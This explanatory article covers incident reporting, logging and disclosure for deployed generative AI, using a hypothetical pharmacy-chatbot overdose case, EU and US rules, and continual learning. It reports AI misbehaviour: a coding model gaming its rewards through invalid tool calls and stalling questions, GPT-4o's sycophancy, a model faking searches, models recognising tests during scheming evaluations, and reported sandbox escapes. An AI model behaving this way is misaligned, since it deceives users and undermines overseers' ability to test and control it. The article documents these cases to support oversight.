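# Incident reporting and disclosure duties for generative AI systems after public release

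## What a developer can know only after release

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or computer code on request. The best known are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. By early 2026 almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI for work and learning, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. The companies that build these systems test them before release but, much like drug makers, keep learning what their products do for as long as people use them. Incident reporting covers what a company records of this later knowledge, what it must tell an authority, and what everyone else is told.

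In July 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found only two jurisdictions, China and the European Union, that had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. California and New York have since passed their own statutes, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares with the European rules.

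### The parts of a chatbot

The central part of a chatbot is a large neural network, called the model. Training sets the network's numerical weights, which determine how it responds to an input. People use the model as part of a system that the developer builds around it. The system has several other parts, each of which can fail separately.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. It sets the model's tone and lists what it should refuse. Filters block material that breaks the developer's rules, whether the user typed it or the model produced it. Memory carries details about a user from one conversation to the next. Search retrieves web pages for the model to use in its answer. Tools let the system run programs, send emails and make payments.

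A model that has passed all its tests can still be part of a product that fails. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) gives unauthorised transactions and half-completed workflows as examples of risks that the product may introduce and that tests of the model never measured. The distinction between model and product also matters for repairs, because a developer can rewrite standing instructions in an evening, while replacing a model takes longer and may introduce new faults.

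### Why tests miss what users find

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. Before release, the company's behavioural tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The update reached everyone on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that ChatGPT had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it was flattering users, but also validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

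Some of this was avoidable, because OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy internally for a while but had no release test that measured it. Still, no list of tests would have closed the gap completely. A developer can infer a system's public behavior from a test only if the sample is large enough to show the failure, the test inputs resemble real ones, and there is some reason to think that passing reflects a general property of the system and not just skill at the test. These conditions are hard to meet, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) treats them as minimum requirements for any such inference.

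Pre-release tests can be too small to reveal rare failures. Test sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of questions, while deployed models handle billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). If a failure has probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations therefore has about a 0.01% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 conversations, but is almost certain to appear in a billion.

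| Conversations | Chance of at least one failure | Expected number of failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.0001 |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 100 million | 99.995% | 10 |
| 1 billion | practically certain | 100 |

Jones and colleagues developed a method that can partly forecast the risks of wide use from a smaller test. For each question, they estimated the probability of a harmful answer, either by sampling many answers or by computing it directly, rather than recording a single pass or fail. They then fitted a line to the ten riskiest questions on a logarithmic scale and extended it to larger numbers of questions. From 900 questions they forecast the worst risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. A factor of ten is still a wide margin, and the method assumes that the test questions come from the same mix as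 the ones users ask.

Test prompts usually don't resemble what ordinary users send, because developers pick them for being difficult or dangerous. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to get round this at OpenAI using about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations. They cut conversations off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and compared the rate of misbehaviour in these replays with the rate after release. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction 84% of the time. OpenAI's standard set of hard prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On those types, the replays were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the hard prompts.

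The replays would also have caught "calculator hacking", a fault that arrived with GPT-5.1, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. But for the later GPT-5.4, the forecast from the replays was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Averaged over all 20 types of misbehaviour, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that nothing would change. Old conversations are also a poor guide to how people will use a tool that did not exist at the time.

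Finally, models can often tell a test from real use. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from the public. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the test transcripts as tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. The cues were mostly crude, such as exam-style questions. Recognising a test does not prove that a model behaves differently in one. Still, in tests of whether a model would scheme or cheat, the model's written reasoning discussed how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of cases, against 0.12% in real traffic. Such reasoning also seemed to influence the model's actions more often in those tests. A clean result on that kind of test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave with real users.

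The way people use a system also changes after release. OpenAI wrote after the sycophancy episode that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen much less of a year earlier. Developers writing tests before that change could hardly have given such use enough weight.

### Hazards, near misses and harm events

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website, and parents ask it about a children's fever syrup that comes in ordinary and concentrated strengths. The chatbot's search tool sometimes fetches the dosing page for the ordinary syrup when the parent has the concentrated one. Wei and Heim call this kind of defect a hazard, meaning something about a system that makes it able to do harm, whether or not it has done any yet. If the chatbot recommends a dose four times too large and a father notices that it doesn't match the label on the bottle,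 that is a near miss, because the advice could have caused harm but did not. If a mother follows the same advice and her daughter ends up in hospital, that is a harm event.

People notice when they are harmed, but a hazard that has not yet hurt or nearly hurt anyone is found only if somebody looks for it. Near misses are valuable because they are much more common than harm. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and under 1% did major harm, and another estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harm event. Nobody knows whether the ratios are the same for chatbots.

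Writers on the subject disagree about what counts as an "incident". Wei and Heim include near misses as well as harm, while others count only events in which harm occurred. The narrower sense is easier to keep straight because it separates incidents from near misses. Sidhu and colleagues raise the problem of how to count incidents, which neither definition solves. If one faulty model gives the same bad advice to 400 families, it is unclear whether that is one incident or 400.

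### Where the idea came from

Aviation and medicine were collecting incident reports long before generative AI existed. The United States has run a confidential reporting system for aviation since 1975, and it has gathered more than two million reports. Hospitals, drug companies and device makers report injuries and malfunctions to health authorities.

In 2018 members of the Partnership on AI, a body founded by researchers at Apple, Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, were discussing how to classify AI failures and realised that nobody had collected any to classify. Sean McGregor, an engineer at the meeting, took on the job of building AI's version of the aviation databases, according to The Next Web (2021). Partnership on AI's *AI Incident Database* went public on 18 November 2020. Announcing it in Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, McGregor explained that in aviation a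 cockpit fire is an "incident" if the crew put it out quickly and an "accident" if it burns them. In AI, "incident" has drifted towards the second meaning. McGregor made the academic case for the database in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, arguing that companies kept repeating one another's mistakes because the field had no "collective memory" of them.

Governments took up the question through the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its staff presented a first note on a common reporting framework in November 2022, and an expert group began work in January 2023. In October 2023 the OECD (2023) published a survey of how different fields define an incident. In May 2024, Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, defined an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development,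 use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. The definition covers misuse and psychological harm. They classify near misses, events that could plausibly have led to such harm but did not, as hazards. According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, the purpose was to give regulators in different countries the same reference points while leaving each of them free to decide how much to cover.

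The OECD also runs an AI Incidents Monitor, which gathers cases from the news media. The AI Incident Database relies heavily on the press too, and its "reports" are typically published articles about an event. Both therefore depend on failures becoming public, so neither would include the case of the father who checked the pharmacy label.

### Logs, reports and disclosures

The developer may well have a record of the user's conversation. Whether anyone else learns of it depends on three separate duties that discussions tend to treat as one. Wei and Heim found "reporting", "sharing" and "disclosure" used interchangeably. Of the 30 articles they examined closely, 13 did not specify who would send the reports, who would receive them, or both.

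A log is the developer's own record of what the system received, what it did and how it was configured at the time. A report is a formal account of an incident sent to an authority, often in confidence. A disclosure is information given to anyone else, such as the injured person, the police, investors, other companies or the public. OpenAI's public account of the sycophancy episode was a disclosure. Each can happen without the others. A company can report a death to a regulator without telling the newspapers, or keep perfect logs and tell nobody. They should also contain different information. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose that only governments receive commercially sensitive details of how a company trains its models, while information about harms, near misses and safeguards also goes to independent experts and to rival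 developers that contribute information of their own.

Incident reporting involves five parties, all present in the pharmacy case. The company that built the chatbot is the developer (EU law says "provider"). The pharmacy chain, which uses it to serve customers, is the deployer. The mother is the user. Her daughter, who did not use the chatbot, is an affected third party. The authority is the public body that the law names to receive reports. None of them has all the information. The hospital knows what happened to the girl and the developer knows which model version was running, but neither has both facts.

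Suppose the chatbot gives the mother the wrong dose and the child falls ill. The log keeps the conversation, the model version, the standing instructions in force and the page that the search tool fetched. No filter reacts, because the answer looks like any other health advice. The error is detected when a hospital doctor asks the mother where she got the figure and telephones the pharmacy, which alerts the developer. The developer's staff find the conversation, confirm the error and find 40 more conversations that contain it. They classify the event as a serious injury to health to which their system contributed, and conclude that the law obliges them to report it. They send the authority a short first report with what they know, and a fuller one once they understand the cause. The authority asks for the logs and for a list of other deployers whose chatbots use the same search tool. Meanwhile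 the pharmacy writes to the other 40 customers to disclose the error. On the first day, the developer changes the standing instructions so that the chatbot sends all questions about doses to a pharmacist. Some weeks later, it repairs the search tool and adds the two syrups to its tests. Had the log not recorded which page the search tool fetched, the developer could still have changed the instructions, but it would have had to guess what to repair.

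## What developers should log

To find out why the pharmacy's chatbot gave the wrong dose, an investigator has to rebuild everything that reached the model before it answered, much of which the mother never saw. A full record of the exchange might look like this, with invented entries:

| Field | Entry | Use to an investigator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 3 November 2026, 21:14:07 UTC | Matching the exchange to software changes and hospital notes |
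| Conversation | c-7f31, second message | Finding what came before and after |
| User | u-58c2 (a pseudonym) | Linking one person's conversations without the name |
| Model version | Snapshot of 18 September 2026 | Identifying the exact weights |
| Standing instructions | Version 14 | Knowing which rules applied that evening |
| Memory used | "Has a daughter aged three" | Seeing details the mother did not type |
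| User's message | "How much of the concentrated fever syrup can I give her?" | Knowing what she asked |
| Tool call | Search for "fever syrup dose age 3" | Comparing the query with the question |
| Retrieved document | Saved copy of the dosing page for ordinary syrup | Checking the source of the dose |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, random seed 48213 | Rerunning the exchange under the same conditions |
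| Filter scores | Question 0.02, answer 0.04; filters block at 0.80 | Explaining why no filter stopped the answer |
| Answer | "Give her 10 ml" | Establishing what the mother read |

This record makes the error easy to trace. The mother wrote "concentrated", but the search query omitted the word. The search tool returned the wrong page, for a syrup a quarter as strong, and the model accurately copied the dose from that page.

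Security bodies recommend shorter lists. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, sets a minimum of prompts, outputs, tool calls, search queries and the identity of the user or system behind each interaction. These records are enough to spot the missing word, but they don't show which model version or standing instructions were running, and developers change both often. *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2026), by the head of the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with security incidents, lists model version history among the evidence that customers tend to lack. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also recommends logging changes to plugins, the add-ons that give a chatbot new abilities. If a system's weights change through use, developers also need to save copies of them.

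The record has to contain a copy of any page the system retrieved, because a link may later lead to different text, for example if a pharmacy corrects its page the next morning. Standing instructions take less room because thousands of conversations share the same wording. The developer can store each version once and put only its number in the record.

### Rerunning a conversation

The sampling settings matter because a model doesn't give one fixed answer to a question. At each step it assigns a score z to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the system draws one at random. The temperature T controls how strongly the draw favours high scores:

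p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Suppose the system is choosing between two tokens with scores of 2 and 1. It picks the first 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 88% of the time at 0.5. A fault that is rare at one temperature can be common at another, so an investigator who reruns the mother's question at the wrong temperature may wrongly conclude that the answer was unusual.

The log has to include the answer itself, because rerunning the prompt may not reproduce it, even with the right settings and the same random seed. Large systems process many users' requests together, and tiny rounding differences between batches can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Reruns are still useful for estimating how often the failure happens and finding its cause. Staff could put the mother's question to the same model version 500 times with the original page,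 then 500 times with the page for the concentrated syrup. If the overdose appears in nearly every run of the first set and almost none of the second, the page caused it. If it appears in both, they have to look for another cause.

Some of the evidence is not in the conversation logs. Sidhu and colleagues separate technical context, such as user interactions and changes in permissions, from organisational context, such as documented safeguards, design changes and the approvals behind them. In the pharmacy's case, the organisational context might include a September email in which an engineer warned that the search tool confused similar products, and a manager's decision to launch anyway.

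The pharmacy and the developer each hold part of the evidence, so they need a shared request number to join their records, and their clocks must agree. In *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, Help Net Security reported that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had warned that a fully connected log source can still be useless if its data arrive late, lack key details or have unreliable timestamps. If the developer's clock runs ten minutes slow, an investigator may attribute the overdose to a software version that the developer had already replaced.

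People investigating an incident tend to settle on an explanation early. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore recommends that a response team secure the logs, note the model versions and record the full sequence of prompts and outputs before anyone's preferred account becomes the official one. This seems right, and it takes little work if the logs already exist.

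### Records of what an agent did

An agent is a system that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as sending emails or moving money, with little supervision. Its written answers may be the least important evidence after an incident. Goli (2026) observes in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* that security teams can usually say what an agent is allowed to do, and asks whether they can prove what it did.

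In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others said their models had escaped from sandboxes, the isolated environments where companies test them, and had hacked real organisations and websites. In October, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on this problem. Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many of the companies' own researchers thought there might have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes. The estimate is so loose that probably nobody had records good enough to count them.

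*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, lists "Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence" as the fifth of its ten practices. The agencies place it in the response stage alongside shutting down unwanted activity, and the two can conflict. They also advise companies to run agents on single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning machines that exist for one task. A company that deletes such a machine before copying its logs elsewhere loses the evidence in them.

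The agencies' guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the actions. Suppose an agent that pays a company's invoices sends £9,000 to a stranger. If hidden text in an invoice told it to, the agencies count the payment as instructed and would not treat it as primarily a control incident. They would if the invoice contained no such text. An investigator needs a copy of what the agent read to tell these cases apart.

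The company also needs a record of the exact instructions it gave the agent, because without one nobody can show that the agent exceeded its task. The agencies recommend writing down every agent's scope and limits. They also recommend sending any network access through a monitored gateway, which creates a second record that doesn't depend on the agent's own account. That second record matters for the kinds of incident NSA (2026) gave as examples: contact with unauthorised systems, removal of sensitive data, and break-ins through security flaws. An agent that can exploit security flaws might also be able to alter a log on the machine it runs on, so the log is safest where the agent can't write to it.

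The agencies wrote this voluntary guidance mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks, but they note that it may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. A pharmacy chatbot that only answers questions is very different from these agents.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act has the most explicit logging rules, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, providers monitor it after release, and deployers monitor how it runs. Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must cover the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match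 and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the provider has to work out which events serve the Act's purposes.

Article 19 requires the provider, and Article 26 the deployer, to keep automatically generated logs that are under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change that minimum. Because the duty covers only logs under each party's control, most of it falls on the developer if the developer runs the chatbot on its own servers and the pharmacy receives only the answers.

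These duties often don't apply to an ordinary chatbot, because whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what its provider intends it for. A system can be high-risk if it is meant for a listed sensitive use, such as hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, policing or border control. It can also be high-risk if it is, or helps keep safe, a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as a lift or medical device. A general assistant that helps with recipes and emails fits neither category, even if some users ask it about medicines every day. The Act does require providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and document serious incidents, which is hard to do without logs, but that requirement doesn't specify which fields to record or a minimum time to keep conversations.

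The pharmacy's chatbot could count as a medical device, and so as high-risk, if its provider markets it for working out a child's dose. It may not if the provider markets it as a shopping assistant that happens to answer health questions, even though the mother would see the same chat window and her daughter would be just as ill.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for those uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents but does not require them to keep conversation logs.

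### Company policies and technical standards

Because few laws cover chatbot logging, most of it depends on company policy. Sidhu and colleagues read the public safety frameworks of 11 developers. Many mention logging prompts and model calls, or infrastructure changes, and about half describe a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents. Six clearly commit to monitoring their models' output, while the other five, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, do so only in vague or high-level terms. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA describe a way to trace output after it leaves the system. NVIDIA's method is to embed a watermark, a hidden statistical or visual signature, in what its models generate.

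In the survey's summaries of the 11 policies, only Anthropic's mentions keeping logs, and it gives no retention period. The companies may well keep more than these public documents promise, but injured users and regulators can't rely on unpublished practices.

Technical standards could fill the gap, but they are at an early stage. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging, had reached the draft stage by 2025. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many software companies use for their logs, has been developing common field names for generative AI, including the model, the temperature and the tool calls. Shared names would make it possible to combine the pharmacy's records with the developer's without weeks of translation, but they wouldn't determine what a company must keep or for how long.

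General guidance on logs is older and more settled. NIST published a draft revision of its log management guide in October 2023, but the guide covers cybersecurity as a whole. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring and evidence collection as areas for future work, along with an update of its main guide to incident response. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for advanced AI.) A developer who wants an official checklist for chatbot logs therefore has to assemble one from several sources.

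### Keeping only a sample

A company with a billion conversations a day may not want to keep them all. Plain text needs little storage, since a billion conversations at 10 kilobytes each come to 10 terabytes, which fits on one large disk. Copies of retrieved pages and long agent traces take far more space. Searching the logs is harder than storing them. Johnson reported that Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluator METR, told Congress that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models in testing because of the volume of data.

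Developers can keep a random sample of conversations. If a fault occurs in n of all conversations and the developer keeps a share s of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one occurrence is 1 − (1 − s)^n. For a 1% sample and 100 occurrences, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Occurrences | Keeping 0.1% | Keeping 1% | Keeping 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
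| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 65% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.997% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99.996% | practically certain |

A developer that keeps a random 1% of its logs will have a 95% chance of holding at least one example of a fault only once the fault has occurred about 300 times. That is fine if the fault is harmless, but unacceptable if each occurrence involves a child's overdose.

A developer may also hold an example without noticing it. If reviewers or automated checks recognise the fault half the time, the chance of catching at least one of 100 occurrences in a 1% sample falls from 63% to 39%. The formula also assumes that the developer picks each conversation independently. If it instead picks 1% of users and keeps all their conversations, and the 100 occurrences come from only 20 people, the chance of holding any of them drops to 18%. However, picking users preserves evidence of harms that build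 up over weeks of conversation with the same person.

The pharmacy's developer found 41 faulty conversations, including the mother's. If it had kept only a 1% sample of conversations, it would have had a 34% chance of holding at least one of the 41 and a 1% chance of holding hers. It would almost certainly have missed some of the others, so the pharmacy could not have written to all of those customers. Developers can use a sample to detect a common fault and estimate how common it is, but not to identify everyone it affected.

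Keeping every conversation that a filter flags and a small sample of the rest works well for faults the filters already recognise. The mother's answer scored 0.04 against a threshold of 0.80, so it would have had only a 1% chance of being kept. Keeping every conversation about medicines for some months would have been better, although those are among the conversations that users would least like a company to keep.

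### Deletion and the ChatGPT preservation order

The Cloud Security Alliance notes that prompts routinely contain personal and confidential data, and advises companies to keep logging but treat the logs as archives of sensitive data. This is sensible advice, but logging still conflicts with privacy, because a log detailed enough to reconstruct a conversation can also expose the person who had it. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and about other people who never consented, such as the three-year-old with a fever.

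The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars companies from keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, and often lets people have their data erased. Exceptions to the right of erasure include data that a company needs to meet a duty under EU or national law, or to bring or defend a legal claim. California also gives consumers a right to have their data deleted, with exceptions for security and legal duties. These exceptions can let a company keep a conversation that is evidence of an injury despite a deletion request, provided that someone has already recognised it as evidence.

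Business customers can also sign zero-retention contracts, under which the developer doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers after processing them. Law firms and hospitals have obvious reasons to want this. But if the pharmacy had such a contract, the developer could not have looked for the other 40 conversations, and finding them would have depended on what the pharmacy kept. Sidhu and colleagues note that deployers may not be able to monitor everything users supply either. A workable compromise is for the deployer to keep the text and the developer to keep the time, request number, model version and filter scores, since someone with only one set of records could learn little about a patient.

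These interests conflicted sharply in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge at the federal court in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where users had asked for the deletion or privacy law might require it. The news publishers argued that deleted chats could show people using ChatGPT to read articles without paying. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, but now had to keep them indefinitely for users of its free and ordinary paid versions and for many businesses that built products on its models. The order did not cover customers with zero-retention contracts, whose conversations OpenAI did not store.

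OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the case, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. The GDPR's exception for legal duties fit the order poorly, because the exception covers duties under European law and the order came from an American court. In October 2025 Wang approved an agreement that ended the general duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September, though OpenAI still had to keep much of what it had already preserved. Wang then ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein affirmed that decision in January 2026.

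The order preserved evidence but had a serious drawback. For more than four months, millions of people wrongly believed that the delete button erased their chats. A user who learns this may stop confiding in chatbots, which may not be a bad thing, or may move to a service that keeps no records, leaving investigators without evidence.

### Keeping less while preserving evidence

A legal hold, a narrower version of the same tool, suspends deletion for particular records. Suppose the developer normally deletes conversations after 30 days. When the hospital doctor calls, the developer's staff freeze the mother's conversation, search the remaining logs for the same fault, freeze the 40 matches and save the search tool's settings. Everything else still expires on schedule. A named person approves the hold and sets a date for reviewing it, so that the frozen records aren't kept indefinitely.

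This works only if someone notices the harm before the records expire. Saul advises companies to check that they keep logs for at least their mean time to detection, the average delay before they notice an incident. That is too short for rare and slow harms. If the delays follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few very long, a company that keeps logs for exactly the average delay will have lost the evidence in 37% of incidents. To still have the evidence in 95% of incidents, it needs to keep logs for about three times the average delay, or 90 days if the average is 30. The mother's case came to light in a day or two, but a chatbot that slowly deepens someone's depression might go unnoticed for half a year.

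Pseudonyms reduce the harm if a log leaks or an employee reads it out of curiosity. The developer replaces the account number with a code such as u-58c2 and stores the key separately, under different people's control. It can then still link a user's conversations and, with the key, find the customers it has to warn, which would be impossible with truly anonymous logs. The text itself may still identify people, for example when a mother mentions her daughter's name, school and hospital. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from cleaned data. Under the GDPR, data that the developer can still link to a person with its key remain personal data.

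Developers can also delete the conversations and keep only totals, such as the number of questions about each medicine and the page that supplied each answer. A sudden rise in answers from the ordinary syrup's page might prompt someone to look, and totals reveal very little about any one parent. But staff have to choose what to count in advance, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that it may be unclear which measures will later matter for judging the severity of harm. Before the girl fell ill, probably no one would have thought to count the searches that had dropped the word "concentrated".

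## Systems with fixed weights and systems that keep learning

A log entry that names the model version is only useful if investigators can retrieve that version. With most chatbots this is easy, because the weights stay the same for weeks or months and the developer can keep a copy. A few products now get new weights every few hours, so the version that caused an incident may be gone before anyone reports it.

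A system's answer y can be written as a function of the things that shape it:

y = f(W, I, M, R, x, ε)

W stands for the model's weights, I for the standing instructions, M for memory, R for retrieved text, x for the conversation so far and ε for the random draw of each token. Two people who type the same question can get different answers from the same weights because the stored memory, retrieved text or random draws differ. An investigator wants to know which of these terms changed before the bad answer, and what changed it.

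| Design | What changes through use | When the weights change | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen weights | The conversation | When the developer releases a new version | ChatGPT with memory switched off |
| Frozen weights with memory | The conversation and M | When the developer releases a new version | ChatGPT with memory switched on |
| Periodic retraining on feedback | The conversation, M, and W at the next release | Every few weeks or months | GPT-4o in 2024 and 2025 |
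| Weights updated in service | The conversation, W, and M if the system has a memory | Every few hours | Cursor's Tab and Composer |

In every row, the developer can rewrite I at any time, and R changes whenever someone edits a web page. Only the systems in the bottom row are continually learning systems; the rest are fixed-weight systems.

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, defines learning more broadly. It treats everything a system carries over from its past as one changing state, and counts memory and even a long conversation as forms of continual learning. This broader definition has merit, because a chatbot with six months of memories about a user may behave quite differently from the one its developer tested. But a developer can fix a problem caused by a harmful memory or document by deleting it, while nobody knows how to reliably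 remove the same thing once the system has learned it into its weights, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out.

### Products that learn from live use

The best-known chatbots don't update their weights as people talk to them. Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (December 2025) that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that could update itself through everyday use. One reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns new tasks gets worse at old ones. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives this as the reason current language models are largely static.

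The clearest exceptions come from Cursor, a code editor with AI built in. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts the suggestion or ignores it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how these choices change the weights. In a simplified version of their method, an accepted suggestion earns the model a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is

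0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. Training towards a higher reward therefore teaches the model to stay quiet unless it has at least a one-in-four chance of being right. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so they accepted about as many as before with fewer interruptions.

The method needs fresh data from the current version, so Cursor releases a new version and collects the results every 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day when Jackson and colleagues wrote, or between 25 and 33 million per version.

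In March 2026 Cursor described a similar process for Composer, a model that writes and edits code on request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights and runs a set of tests before release.

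Composer also learned to game its rewards while in service. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Tests of the original model could not have found these faults because they developed later.

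Shopify also uses production experience to retrain an agent that turns users' questions into database queries, according to ZenML, a machine-learning software company that collects such case studies. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* predicts that learning in the weights will take hold first in narrow tools like these, which get plentiful and clear feedback. A programmer who rejects a bad edit gives a useful signal within seconds, but feedback to a chatbot can be misleading, as when a parent thanks it for the wrong dose.

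Even Cursor's products keep the same weights for a few hours at a time. Each version passes some tests before the next one replaces it. This process could also be described as ordinary retraining done very fast, which makes it hard to draw a legal line between systems with fixed weights and systems that keep learning.

### Tay

The usual example of a chatbot corrupted by its users is Tay, which Microsoft's research arm and Bing search team launched on Wednesday 23 March 2016, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. Tay posted on Twitter in the style of a young American woman. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within hours Tay was posting racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. On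 the Friday, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but he didn't say what the vulnerability was.

Many of Tay's worst posts required no learning, because Tay would repeat a sentence when a user told it to, and users then shared screenshots. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that Tay began by parroting users and ended up generating offensive posts of its own. For example, when asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, "the inventor of atheism".

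Nobody seems to have dictated that answer, but this doesn't prove that Tay learned it from Twitter users that day. The phrasing could have come from the public data Microsoft built Tay with, or from earlier messages in the same conversation. Tay also called feminism a cancer in one post and wrote "i love feminism now" in another, which looks more like echoing whoever was talking than a lasting change. The popular story that Twitter taught a chatbot to be a Nazi in a day is plausible for some of the posts but unproven.

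Saved copies of Tay could have shown where its abuse came from. Microsoft staff could have asked a copy from Wednesday morning and a copy from 16 hours later the same innocent questions in new conversations. If only the later copy gave abusive answers, Tay had learned the abuse from users, but if both did, the fault was there at launch. Microsoft may have run such a test, but it has not published one.

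### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The sycophantic version of GPT-4o had fixed weights, so it did not learn during conversations. User feedback still contributed to its sycophancy through training before the release.

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch in May 2024. In the reinforcement learning stage of each update, the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The April 2025 update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

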